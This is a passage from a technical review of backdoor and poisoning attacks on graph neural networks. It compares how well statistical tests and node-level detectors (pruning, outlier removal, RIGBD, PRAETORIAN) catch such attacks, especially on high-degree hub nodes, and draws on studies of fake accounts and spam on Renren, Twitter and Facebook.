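The tests are weaker still against an attacker who knows which one the defender will use. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined four measures on Cora: the likelihood-ratio test on degree, and KS tests on degree, clustering and node homophily.

They first ran PGD without regard to detection, adding between 4% and 20% extra edges. For the adapted attack, they had PGD propose four times as many edges as the budget allowed. Then, separately for each of the four measures, they added edges from this pool one at a time, always choosing the edge that kept that measure lowest.

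Adapting the attack reduced the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. It lowered attack performance by at most two percentage points. Against the clustering and likelihood-ratio tests, the adapted attacks were slightly more damaging than the originals. The attacker evidently had many harmful edges to choose from and could discard the conspicuous ones with little loss of performance.

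Jo and colleagues then asked how large an adapted attack must be before each test detects it. The scores stayed close to zero until the attacker had added about 5% to 12% more edges. No measure reached significance at the 5% level until the attack exceeded 10% of the graph's edges, or roughly 530 edges on Cora. The degree test detected Structack on the same graph with 50 edges.

Two features of the experiment favour the attacker. Each adapted attack had to evade only one measure, so a defender who ran all four might have caught some of them. Jo and colleagues also used the conventional significance level for the likelihood-ratio test. Nettack's much stricter threshold would detect a change in $R$ about 31 times smaller, so it would probably have flagged the attack much earlier.

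The weakness extended beyond Cora. On six graphs, including a social network and two networks of Wikipedia pages, the existing measures mostly failed to flag adapted attacks that added 2% more edges. Jo and colleagues propose replacing these measures with a model that learns to score individual edges.

### A backdoor is too small for these tests

Backdoor attacks change far fewer edges than the attacks in these experiments. Dai and colleagues' largest attack, on OGB-arxiv, poisoned 160 nodes with triggers of up to three nodes each. Each trigger adds at most three internal edges and one edge joining it to the poisoned node, so the attack adds at most 640 edges to a graph that has 1,166,243, an increase of 0.055%. That is about 1/180 of the 10% rate that the adapted attacks on Cora had to exceed.

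This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the KS test is more sensitive on a larger graph. It is safer to calculate the largest gap the backdoor could cause. The attack adds up to 480 trigger nodes and changes the degree of 160 existing nodes, so at most 640 nodes can contribute to the gap. The table shows the same calculation for all four of Dai and colleagues' budgets.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | Largest possible gap in degree | Gap needed for significance |
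|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 0.81% | 1.4% |
| Flickr | 80 | 0.36% | 0.64% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 0.38% | 0.47% |

The KS test on degree can't detect any of these attacks, whether the poisoned nodes are hubs or ordinary. The test on clustering coefficients has the same limits, because attaching a trigger changes the poisoned node's coefficient but not its neighbours' coefficients.

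The likelihood-ratio test is less conclusive. Suppose that OGB-arxiv's degrees followed a power law with an exponent of 2, and that all its nodes had at least two neighbours. $\Lambda$ would be about 0.16 if the poisoned nodes had three neighbours each, and about 0.22 if they were hubs of degree 100. Both values exceed Nettack's threshold of 0.004 but are far below the usual 3.84. The value is slightly higher for hubs because most of the change comes from the new trigger nodes, whose low degrees pull the average down. Edges added to ordinary nodes partly offset this, but edges added to hubs barely do. Hubs therefore don't give a backdoor attacker the advantage they give an attacker who only adds edges.

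Homophily may be the most promising of these measures for detecting a backdoor. Gosch and colleagues discuss earlier work which found that adding malicious nodes can leave an unusual tail in the homophily distribution, while changing only edges barely alters it. However, UGBA requires its trigger edges to join nodes with similar features, which should make such a tail smaller.

### Keeping every degree fixed

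An attacker can evade any test based on degree by leaving every node's degree unchanged. Gosch and colleagues describe a simple way to do this. The attacker replaces an edge between $i$ and $j$ and an edge between $u$ and $v$ with edges from $i$ to $v$ and from $u$ to $j$, so all four nodes keep the same number of neighbours. If $i$ and $j$ belong to one class and $u$ and $v$ to another, both new edges join nodes of different classes. By repeating the swap, an attacker could turn a graph where similar nodes link into one where dissimilar nodes link, without changing the degree distribution.

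Such changes can alter which class a node really belongs to, as well as what a model predicts. Gosch and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes, with average numbers of same-class and different-class edges similar to Cora's. Because they knew how the graphs had formed, they could calculate the most likely class of any node from its features and edges. In one setting, adding one edge from each tested node to a node of the other class changed the most likely class of 9.1% of the tested nodes, and adding three changed it for 46.8%. When they gave each node two more such edges than it had neighbours, the figure was 99.4%. Nettack's experiments allowed the same number of changes per target.

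A model that keeps its old prediction after a node's most likely class has changed looks robust but is wrong. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. In one setting, it made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness against a simple attack. They report that requiring attacks to preserve the degree distribution had no effect on over-robustness. An attack can therefore pass the degree test and still change a node's surroundings so much that its original label no longer fits.

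*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to graphs with several types of nodes, such as papers, authors and subjects. The attacker replaces each edge deleted from a victim with a new edge of the same type. A paper that loses one author link gains another, so the victim's total degree and number of links of each type stay the same.

Blackknife is an evasion attack, not a poisoning attack. With three swaps per victim, it changed 84% of one model's initially correct predictions on ACM (a network of research papers), 69% on DBLP (authors), and 63% on IMDB (films). The victims' degree distribution was identical before and after, so a test on their degrees would not detect the attack.

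The nodes at the other ends of the edges can still change, because the old neighbour loses a link and the new one gains one. A test on the whole graph could therefore detect a small difference, but that difference is tiny if both neighbours are hubs.

A classifier that examines the victim's local surroundings as well as its degree did somewhat better. It reduced Blackknife's success rate on ACM from 84% to 65%. Gao and colleagues had trained the attack to evade a similar classifier, so this one may work better against attackers who don't prepare for it.

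### Who could run these tests

All of these tests need a clean graph for comparison, which many defenders lack. Attackers usually have one because they start from the original graph. This helps explain why attackers in attack papers limit themselves to changes that pass these tests.

A defender with an exact copy of the original graph doesn't need a statistical test. Comparing the copy's edge list with the current graph's would reveal every added or deleted edge, even a single new link to a hub with thousands of neighbours. Comparing the features and labels would reveal the other changes.

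The tests are more useful to an operator who has only an older snapshot of the graph, but natural growth can then look like tampering. Hussain and colleagues therefore consider the comparison impractical for networks that change constantly. In the earlier example of 2,000 nodes, five genuine new links between nodes of degree 2 would exceed Nettack's threshold. About 150 such links would stay within the usual threshold, but so would an attack of the same size.

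Hussain and colleagues suggest using models of how networks grow, or data that record when each edge appeared. An operator could then compare this month's changes with those of earlier months. Hubs would still be difficult, because popular accounts and widely cited papers gain many links in an ordinary month, and one more from a trigger would hardly stand out.

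## Detectors that look for individual poisoned nodes and edges

A backdoor is usually too small to shift a whole graph's statistics, but a defender can search the suspect graph for local traces. Some detectors examine the trigger or the edge that attaches it. Others alter the graph slightly and measure how much each node's prediction changes. This may work less well on poisoned hubs because one trigger is a small part of a hub's neighborhood. The main published tests don't include results by the poisoned node's degree, so comparisons between hubs and ordinary nodes are mostly inferred from how the detectors work.

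### Pruning dissimilar edges

The simplest detector is pruning, which deletes the 10% of edges whose endpoints have the least similar features. Dai and colleagues also tested a stricter version that discards the training labels of the nodes at both ends of each deleted edge. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for attacks on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes.

| Attack | No defence | Pruning | Pruning and label discarding |
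|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 61.0 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| SBA-Gen | 70.8 | 31.2 | 15.3 |
| GTA | 94.8 | 1.4 | 0.04 |

Neither version stopped UGBA, whose triggers resemble the nodes they attach to. With its usual budgets, UGBA still succeeded on more than 90% of triggered nodes on all four graphs.

Dai and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible. On poisoned versions of OGB-arxiv, pruning alone lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points, about as much as UGBA itself did. On the unpoisoned graph, the paper reports a larger drop, from 65.5% to 62.2%. That figure is less certain because the paper's main results give identical accuracies for the two versions of the defence on three of the four clean graphs, which could be a copying error.

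Pruning applies the same test to hubs and ordinary nodes, since the similarity between two nodes' features doesn't depend on degree. Label discarding affects hubs much more, because a node loses its label if any of its edges is in the pruned tenth, and hubs have more edges. If dissimilar edges were spread evenly, a node with three links would keep its label 73% of the time, and a hub with 100 links would keep it about three times in 100,000. A false label on a hub would almost certainly be removed, even if the trigger's own edge passed the check. Nearly every correctly labelled hub would lose its label too, so a missing label wouldn't indicate that a hub had been poisoned.

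UGBA still succeeded on 91.0% of triggered nodes on OGB-arxiv with label discarding, which is an indirect clue about which nodes it poisoned. If the program had mostly chosen large hubs, as the printed rule suggests, the defence should have removed nearly all its false labels and the backdoor should have failed. The result fits better with the program choosing nodes of modest degree. It isn't conclusive, because dissimilar edges aren't spread evenly and some hubs may have none.

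### Learned edge scores and homophily

An attacker can easily anticipate a fixed similarity cut-off. Jo and colleagues instead trained a model to score how likely each edge is to come from an attack, and it had the best result in 23 of 28 comparisons with other edge scorers. They studied attacks that change edges between existing nodes, so the result may not apply to backdoors, which add new nodes.

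A learned scorer might do better on hubs because it can take degree into account if that helps separate attack edges from genuine ones. But it might do worse, because a hub in a citation network may already have neighbours from many fields, so one more unusual neighbour could look normal.

A detector can also score nodes by homophily, using the measure described earlier. If all neighbours have the same degree, one added trigger node contributes 1/3 of the weighted sum at a node that had two neighbours, but only 1/101 at a hub that had 100.

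A defender could check the trigger node's homophily instead, but a hub can help to hide the trigger there too, because the measure gives high-degree neighbours less weight. For example, a trigger might consist of three linked nodes, one of which is joined to the poisoned node. The poisoned node supplies 29% of the weight in that trigger node's sum over its neighbours if the poisoned node's degree is three, and 7% if its degree is 101. A mismatch between trigger and hub therefore has less effect on the score. A one-node trigger doesn't have this advantage, because the poisoned node is its only neighbour and cosine similarity ignores scale, so the neighbour's weight doesn't change the score.

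Homophily is also harder to measure in locally private graph learning, where users add random noise to their data before sending it to a server. The noise makes genuine neighbours look less alike, so a low homophily score is weaker evidence of an attack.

### Removing outliers

Cosine similarity doesn't measure how large feature values are. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) found that this left UGBA with a weakness. Its triggers' feature values were in similar proportions to those of the nodes they joined but were much larger, so the triggers lay far outside the range of ordinary nodes.

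To find such outliers, Zhang and Dai used DOMINANT, an autoencoder for graphs. An autoencoder compresses data and then tries to rebuild them, and it usually rebuilds common patterns better than rare ones. They trained it on the poisoned graph and deleted the 3% of nodes whose features and links it rebuilt least accurately. On Pubmed, with 40 poisoned nodes, this cut GTA's success rate from 86.6% to zero and UGBA's from 92.3% to zero. It hardly affected the two SBA attacks, whose triggers imitate the statistics of real nodes, but those attacks succeed only about 30% of the time.

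Clean accuracy on the unpoisoned graphs changed by no more than about 0.2 points. But deleting 3% of the roughly 15,800 nodes in the Pubmed training graph removes about 475, and the attack adds at most 120 trigger nodes. At least about three in four of the deleted nodes were therefore genuine, and on a clean graph all of them would be.

Zhang and Dai then introduced DPGBA, an attack whose triggers have features within the normal range. After outlier removal, it still succeeded on 91% to 96% of triggered nodes, depending on the graph and model. DPGBA chooses its poisoned nodes at random, with no degree penalty. On OGB-arxiv it poisons 565 nodes, so if hubs are the 1% of nodes with the highest degree, it should poison five or six of them. Evading this detector evidently depends on the trigger and doesn't require avoiding hubs.

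*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later found outlier removal much less effective. It removed outliers only during training, and on Pubmed GTA still succeeded 94.9% of the time and UGBA 52.3%. Zhang and Dai had also removed outliers from the new nodes awaiting prediction, including their triggers, which probably explains much of the difference. In one case, outlier removal also reduced clean accuracy far more than in Zhang and Dai's test, from 62.7% to 38.9% on OGB-arxiv under GTA.

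Outlier removal may delete hubs whether or not an attacker has poisoned them. An autoencoder has to reconstruct 100 links for a hub with 100 neighbours, but only three for a node with three. If the errors add up over a node's links, hubs are more likely to be among the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. Removing those nodes would take a poisoned hub and its false label out of the training data, but it would also remove many clean hubs.

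### Dropping edges at random

In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for poisoned nodes using the model's predictions, so that the method wouldn't depend on what a trigger looks like. They reasoned that the prediction for a poisoned node should change sharply when the node loses the edge to its trigger. Testing every edge separately is slow, and it fails when two edges join a trigger to a node, because the remaining edge keeps the trigger active. Their defence, RIGBD, therefore drops many edges at once.

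1. The defender trains a model on the poisoned graph. In this model each node's prediction uses only its neighbours' features, not its own.
2. The defender deletes each edge with a probability of one half, records every node's new prediction, and repeats this 20 times from the original graph. A node that would lose all its neighbours keeps them.
3. Each node's score is the total difference between its original prediction $p_i$ and its new predictions $p_i^k$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

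$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\,p_i^k\big).$$

4. The defender ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the top node's label as the target class. Moving down the list, the defender stops at the first two consecutive nodes with other labels and flags the nodes above them.
5. The defender trains a new model, penalising it for assigning the flagged nodes to the target class.

In tests on six graphs, RIGBD cut the success rates of three attacks (GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) to 0.34% or less. In every case, at least 90% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. It found between 69.5% (for GTA on Flickr) and 100% of the poisoned nodes.

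The prediction for a clean node with few neighbours might also change when the node loses half of them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by running ten rounds of edge dropping and comparing the scores of clean nodes of degree one, two and three with those of nodes that UGBA had poisoned.

| Graph | Clean, degree 1 | Clean, degree 2 | Clean, degree 3 | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 12.70 |
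| OGB-arxiv | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 10.67 |
| Flickr | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.56 |
| Wisconsin | 0.64 | 1.94 | 1.48 | 6.08 |
| Texas | 0.65 | 1.48 | 1.28 | 4.10 |

Poisoned nodes scored far higher than clean nodes on Cora and OGB-arxiv. The gap was smaller on Wisconsin and Texas, small networks of university web pages where linked pages often belong to different classes. Clean nodes' scores fell from degree two to degree three on all nine graphs tested. Degree-one nodes probably score low because they never lose their only neighbour. The comparison stops at degree three and doesn't split the poisoned nodes by degree.

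Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on how far edge dropping moves a clean node's representation. If $d$ neighbours remain after edges are dropped, the probability of a move larger than $t$ is at most

$$2M\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the number of features, $B$ is the largest feature value and $\rho$ measures the size of the learned weights. They conclude that representations of high-degree nodes vary less, which would make clean hubs unlikely false alarms. The conclusion is plausible, since an average over many neighbours is more stable. However, the proof assumes that every node in the graph has the same degree, so strictly it compares denser graphs with sparser ones, not hubs with their neighbours.

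### Why a poisoned hub could escape RIGBD

The stability that protects clean hubs from false alarms may also hide poisoned ones, because a trigger makes up less of a hub's average. Under a plain mean that includes the node itself, one added trigger neighbour has a weight of 1/4 at a node that had two neighbours and 1/102 at a hub that had 100. Leaving out the node itself, as RIGBD's detection model does, would make the weights 1/3 and 1/101, so removing the trigger would move the hub's average about 34 times less than the smaller node's.

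The background variation is also smaller at a hub, but not by as much. When a node loses a random half of its neighbours, its average moves by an amount roughly proportional to one over the square root of its degree, which is about six times smaller for the hub than for the ordinary node. The trigger's effect is therefore about six times smaller relative to that variation at the hub. RIGBD adds to the problem by ranking all nodes in one list, so a poisoned hub has to outscore clean low-degree nodes, whose predictions vary more. Ranking each node only against others of similar degree would remove that disadvantage.

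RIGBD's GCN-style weights limit this argument because they narrow the gap between a trigger's weight at an ordinary node and at a hub. In the earlier GCN example, those weights were 0.22 and 0.05. Very large features could also make up for a trigger's low weight, so triggers like UGBA's might remain visible at hubs, while triggers with ordinary features, like DPGBA's, would be harder to find.

RIGBD would miss a poisoned hub if training tied the false label to the hub's ordinary neighbourhood instead of the trigger, because the hub would then behave more like a mislabelled node than a backdoored one.

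Explanation tools such as GNNExplainer should have the same problem. In whole-graph classification, a defender could run one on each training graph and look for predictions that depend on one small, tightly linked part. But in node classification, the explanation for a poisoned hub might highlight ordinary features and neighbours instead of the trigger.

### False alarms and low homophily

On unpoisoned graphs, RIGBD lowered accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. Its stopping rule limits the damage because the defender stops after two consecutive nodes whose labels differ from that of the top-ranked node. In a clean graph with many classes, this happens quickly, since the top-ranked nodes usually have different labels. But the rule always flags at least the top-ranked node, even when no node is poisoned.

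The rule could work badly where one class dominates, as in fraud detection. Suppose 95% of accounts are legitimate and the top-ranked account is one of them. If the labels were in random order, the defender would go through about 400 accounts before finding two fraudulent ones in a row. The new model would then learn not to classify the legitimate accounts among them as legitimate. Zhang and colleagues' six main graphs each have at least three classes, so their results don't cover this case.

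RIGBD also worked against DPGBA on three graphs with low homophily, each with 20 poisoned nodes. It cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero on Wisconsin, from 93.3% to 3.3% on Cornell and from 92.9% to 3.7% on Texas. It found 70% to 90% of the poisoned nodes, though on Texas three in ten flagged nodes were clean. A check that assumes linked nodes are similar would be expected to do worse, but these graphs are tiny, so 20 poisoned nodes is a large attack.

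### A retest of RIGBD

Yang and colleagues retested RIGBD in 2026 and found it much weaker. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, that remained after the defence.

| Attack | Graph | Poisoned nodes, original test | Poisoned nodes, retest | Success, original test | Success, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Cora | 40 | 10 | 0.00 | 57.7 |
| GTA | Flickr | 160 | 160 | 0.00 | 44.7 |
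| GTA | OGB-arxiv | 565 | 565 | 0.01 | 94.6 |
| UGBA | Cora | 40 | 10 | 0.01 | 92.5 |
| UGBA | Flickr | 160 | 160 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| UGBA | OGB-arxiv | 565 | 565 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| DPGBA | Cora | 40 | 10 | 0.01 | 75.5 |
| DPGBA | Flickr | 160 | 160 | 0.00 | 85.7 |
| DPGBA | OGB-arxiv | 565 | 565 | 0.00 | 61.5 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that RIGBD works against large attacks but not subtle ones. In one example with UGBA, they cut the number of poisoned nodes from 40 to 10 and lowered a pruning threshold, and the attack's success rate after the defence rose from 0.44% to 92.44%. Because they changed both settings, the example can't show which one mattered. The number of poisoned nodes can't be the whole explanation, since the results also differ on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where both tests used the same number. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, RIGBD found 90% of the poisoned nodes on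 Cora when DPGBA poisoned only ten.

Their other explanation is that several edges can connect a trigger to its poisoned node. On OGB-arxiv, their version of DPGBA used three. If RIGBD drops each edge with probability one half, it cuts off a single-edge trigger in about 10 of 20 rounds, but a three-edge trigger in only two or three. Fewer cutoffs would reduce the score without eliminating it. RIGBD's reliability therefore seems to depend on details of the attack that the defender can't know in advance.

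### Correlation and influence in triggers

PRAETORIAN, a defence that Yang and colleagues proposed in May 2026, combines two scores. They argue that a trigger has to influence the poisoned node's prediction either through individual nodes with a strong effect or through several nodes acting together.

For the first score, internal correlation, the defender hides a node's features and has an autoencoder predict them from the node's surroundings. Trigger nodes often follow a distinctive shared pattern, so the autoencoder can predict one from the others. A small prediction error is therefore suspicious, the opposite of Zhang and Dai's outlier detector, which looks for large errors.

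The second score, external influence, measures how much hiding node $i$'s features changes its neighbours' predictions:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i)=\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_j,\bar p_j)+\mathrm{JS}(p_j,\bar p_j)\Big].$$

Here $p_j$ and $\bar p_j$ are neighbour $j$'s class probabilities before and after, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The defender combines the two scores and passes them along the edges to labelled nodes. The defender then finds the largest gap between consecutive scores among the top 10% of labelled nodes and keeps the nodes above it. If fewer than five of these nodes share a label, the defence raises no alarm. If at least five do, the defender trains a new model that learns not to associate the suspicious nodes with that label.

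Across four attacks and four graphs, PRAETORIAN lowered the average attack success rate from 85.0% to 0.55%. Clean accuracy averaged 68.8%, compared with 69.4% for undefended models trained on clean graphs. On average, it found 94.6% of the poisoned nodes, and 98.5% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. It needed both scores, because on OGB-arxiv it found none of GTA's poisoned nodes with internal correlation alone, and none of UGBA's or DPGBA's with external influence alone.

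Success rates after a defence depend on the retraining as well as the detection. When Yang and colleagues deleted the nodes that PRAETORIAN found and retrained normally, the average success rate was still 66%. In one test, RIGBD found only 17% of the poisoned nodes, but its penalty still cut the success rate to 1.9%. The success rate is therefore poor evidence of how much of an attack a detector has found.

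Attacks that combine one-node triggers with true labels partly evaded PRAETORIAN. The most successful, on Cora with ten poisoned nodes, worked on 53.7% of triggered nodes without the defence and 18.1% with it. PRAETORIAN found 28% of the poisoned nodes in that case, and 90% when the attacker poisoned 160. Attacks with large, noisy triggers did more damage, and some kept success rates of 80% or more on Cora, usually with a loss of clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest testing simple degree checks against these attacks, because the attacker has to add many nodes. Such checks would probably work better on ordinary nodes than on hubs, because thirty extra neighbours would raise an ordinary node's degree from 3 to 33, but a hub's only from 100 to 130.

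The poisoned node's degree could affect PRAETORIAN at two points. First, hiding a trigger node changes a hub's prediction less than an ordinary node's, which lowers the trigger's external influence. The internal score should fall less, because it depends mainly on how well the trigger nodes predict one another. Second, the defender passes scores along the edges with weights like those in a GCN, so a hub receives less than a quarter of the suspicion score that an ordinary node would receive from the same trigger. Yang and colleagues could check the combined effect by splitting the poisoned nodes in their existing results by degree.

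Clean hubs face the opposite risk of looking suspicious, because small suspicion scores from their many neighbours add up. In the earlier GCN example, the weights from a hub's 100 neighbours total about 5, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary node. PRAETORIAN counters this by raising scores to at least the third power before passing them on, so small scores count for very little. The external score also averages over a node's neighbours, so a hub doesn't look suspicious merely because it affects many nodes slightly.

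Yang and colleagues tested for false alarms by running the full defence five times on each unpoisoned graph. It flagged no nodes on Cora or Flickr, an average of 2.2 on Pubmed and an average of 3.2 on OGB-arxiv. None of the nodes flagged on Pubmed were among the 100 with the highest degree. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.22 points.

Three of the 11 false alarms on Pubmed were among the top 5% of nodes by degree, compared with about one in 20 expected by chance. This is weak evidence of a bias against hubs, because all 11 came from at most two of the five runs. Yang and colleagues still warn that PRAETORIAN could flag naturally influential nodes, including hubs. They also found that groups of flagged nodes associated with hubs can cause false alarms if a single suspicious node is enough to raise one. Requiring five suspicious nodes with the same label prevents this, but then PRAETORIAN can't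 detect an attack that poisons only four.

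## Observations of fake accounts and fraud in working networks

Papers on poisoning often assume that hubs are hard to tamper with because many people watch them, and that a new link to a hub is conspicuous. Ma and colleagues, for example, barred their attacker from the best-connected nodes. Studies of fake accounts and spam in working networks partly test both assumptions.

The access an attacker needs depends on what they want to do to a hub. They need an account to connect to it and, on networks where friendship is mutual, its owner's consent. Controlling the hub requires its password or its owner's help. To mislabel it, they must mislead whoever supplies the training labels, which may not involve the hub's account.

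### Whether fake accounts approach hubs

Renren was China's largest social network in 2011, with 120 million users. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren had banned, and concluded that such accounts typically target popular users. The evidence is indirect. Three programs for running fake accounts on Renren, one of them named Super Node Collector, were advertised as searching the network for popular users. Yang and colleagues suggest that people with many friends are less careful about accepting strangers, but don't report how many friends the approached users had.

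*Understanding and Combating Link Farming in the Twitter Social Network* (Ghosh, Viswanath and colleagues, 2012) measured which accounts spammers followed. It used a snapshot of the whole network from August 2009, with 55 million accounts, and identified 41,352 spammers that Twitter later suspended. These spammers had followed more than 15 million users, or 27% of the network, so they weren't aiming only at hubs.

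Hubs were the most likely to follow spammers back. The chance of a response rose with a user's number of followers, except among the most popular accounts. Users with few followers rarely responded, although Ghosh and colleagues had expected them to follow back out of politeness. Just 100,000 users supplied 60% of the links that spammers gained, and 71% of these users had more than 1,000 followers, compared with under 0.3% of a random sample. Most appeared to be real people and businesses who followed back almost anyone to build an audience, and they included Barack Obama's campaign account.

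To check this, Ghosh and colleagues opened a new account, posted two tweets and followed 500 of these users. Within three days, 65 of them had followed the account back. That put it in the top 9% of Twitter users by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to links from well-linked users.

On Twitter in 2009, anyone could add a link to a hub by following it, and many hubs followed back. An attacker could therefore change a hub's links without controlling the hub. At least in this way, hubs were easier to alter than ordinary accounts.

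### Whether the approach gives them away

Fake accounts on Renren were easy to recognise from their friend requests and the links among their friends, not from their friends' popularity. In a sample of 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, users accepted 26% of friend requests from the fake accounts and 79% of those from the real ones. The fake accounts also sent requests much faster, and their friends rarely knew one another, with an average clustering coefficient of 0.0006 against 0.0386 for real accounts. A simple rule using these three measures caught 98.7% of the fake accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real ones.

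Approaching hubs might help a fake account pass two of those checks. If hubs accept more strangers, the account's acceptance rate goes up. Its clustering may also go up because hubs often link to one another. Among the 100,000 Twitter users who most often followed spammers, 1.8% of all possible links existed, compared with 0.000065% in the network as a whole.

Facebook's researchers developed a detector that looks at exactly whom a new account approaches. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, introduced SybilEdge, which learns two things about each existing user from past friend requests: how often fake and real accounts approach that user, and how often the user accepts each kind. If $\pi$ is the share of new accounts that are fake, the odds that a new account is fake are

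$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{j}\frac{r_j^{F}}{r_j^{R}}\cdot\frac{A_j^{F}}{A_j^{R}},$$

where the product covers every user $j$ whom the account has approached. Here $r_j^F$ and $r_j^R$ are the probabilities that a fake and a real account would choose $j$, and $A_j^F$ and $A_j^R$ are the probabilities that $j$ would respond to each as $j$ did.

Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, and a new account sends a request to a user whom fake accounts choose twice as often as real accounts do. This user accepts 40% of requests from fake accounts and 80% from real ones. If the user accepts, the probability that the new account is fake stays at 5%, because the choice of user doubles the odds and the acceptance halves them. If the user refuses, the odds rise sixfold and the probability becomes 24%.

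The formula contains no term for the user's degree, but popularity still matters because the operator has to estimate these probabilities from past requests. SybilEdge adds $\phi$ imaginary requests of each kind, which the user accepts at their overall rate, and this pulls the estimates for fake and real accounts together when there are few past requests. In the extreme case where a user has refused every fake and accepted every real account, with equal numbers of each, and $\phi$ is 10, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the new account is real by 1.4 if the user has had four requests and by 41 if the user has had 400.

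A hub's responses to requests can therefore be better evidence of whether an account is fake than an ordinary user's, but only if the hub treats fake and real accounts differently. If a hub accepts every request, its acceptances don't help distinguish fake accounts from real ones, however many requests it has received. The Twitter users who followed back almost anyone are close to this case.

Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of Facebook friend requests and tested it on accounts that joined in the following week. For accounts that had sent more than 15 requests, it reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a random fake account scored as more suspicious than a random real one 91% of the time. When it used only the responses to requests, and not the choice of targets, the AUC was 0.80. In simulations with 10,000 users, SybilEdge worked almost perfectly after about 20 requests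 per user, whether the fake accounts chose targets at random or favoured popular users.

Older detectors that assume homophily did much worse on Facebook. The best of them reached an AUC of 0.77, and some rated well-connected fake accounts as more trustworthy than real users with few friends. Fake accounts could hide well from those detectors by befriending users who accept every friend request.

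The clearest field evidence that approaching hubs can be risky comes from *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (Breuer, Tingley and colleagues, 2023), which followed more than a million new Facebook accounts. Its algorithm, PreAttacK, used only friend requests, before anyone had answered them. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 after an account had sent and received 20 requests in total. Among new fake accounts that eventually befriended a real user, the median account had sent and received 29 requests by the time of its first such friendship.

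PreAttacK tended to miss fake accounts that sent friend requests only to unpopular users, because those users had too little history to be informative. A modified version caught some of these accounts and raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02. An attacker facing this detector therefore has a modest reason to avoid hubs. The detector also needs records of unanswered requests, which are available to the platform but not to an outsider who has only the finished friendship graph.

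Collusionrank, the defence proposed by Ghosh and colleagues, makes some hubs risky to follow for another reason. It gives known spammers a negative score and passes part of it to the users who follow them, then to those users' followers, and so on. Starting from only 600 known spammers, it put 94% of all 41,352 spammers in the bottom tenth of the ranking. Spammers get low scores partly because they follow the same hubs that follow other spammers. But Collusionrank divides each user's score by their number of followers, so an account that follows a hub with 10,000 followers would receive only a ten-thousandth of the hub's score, which would barely lower its own.

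In online shops, attackers link to popular products on purpose. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called "Ride Item's Coattails", in which the attacker clicks on a popular product and a poor one together so that the shop's recommendation system learns to associate them. Li and colleagues describe the attack as well concealed, although their method detected it in data from real shops. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) describes "bandwagon" attacks, in which fake users rate popular items highly to resemble normal customers. Because ordinary customers also often choose popular items, a link to a hub is less conspicuous here than a link to an unpopular item.

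### Controlling a hub

People check whether a Twitter account is automated more often when the account is popular. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed 1.18 million checks that members of the public made between 2020 and 2023 with Botometer, a service that estimates whether an account is automated. The checked accounts had a median of 591 followers, compared with 154 for a background sample of active accounts. Accounts checked more than once had a median of 2,608.

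This evidence only moderately supports the idea that hubs are closely watched. Accounts with more than a million followers made up 0.66% of those checked, and 85% of checked accounts were checked only once. Popular accounts also have more viewers, so the figures don't show that each viewer is more vigilant. Checks were more common when an account was unusually active, which suggests that people respond to what an account visibly does. They could not see a false label in training data.

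An attacker who steals a popular account may have only a short time to use it. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most owners of hijacked Twitter accounts soon got them back. A short takeover might still be long enough for a poisoning attack if the operator collected training data during it.

An attacker could also hire the owner of a well-followed account. For an experiment in *Serf and Turf* (2011), researchers sought workers on ZBJ, a Chinese site for hiring people to do small tasks, to post advertisements on the microblogging network Weibo. They required accounts with at least 3,000 followers and set a budget of $15 for the campaign. An attacker who could buy posts this cheaply could change a well-followed account's features without breaking into it.

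Attackers can also build hubs of their own. Seven of the 41,352 Twitter spammers ranked among the top 10,000 accounts by PageRank, and 304 ranked among the top 100,000. Some laboratory experiments bar the attacker from existing hubs, but that wouldn't prevent an attacker from building new ones.

### Mislabelling a hub

In Dai and colleagues' social network example, the attacker plants false labels by falsely reporting other users. Such reports would probably have had little effect on Facebook, which disabled 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, 99.8% of them before any user had reported them. SybilEdge's training labels came from Facebook's internal classifiers, so an attacker would have needed to fool those instead.

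Fooling a classifier about an established hub should be difficult, because a long history of friendships and posts provides a lot of evidence about the account. According to Breuer and colleagues' 2023 paper, Facebook's classifiers reach an AUC above 0.98 on long-standing accounts. It may be easier for an attacker to run a fake account that passes for real and then becomes popular. The result is also a hub with a false label, but the attacker controls it from the start.

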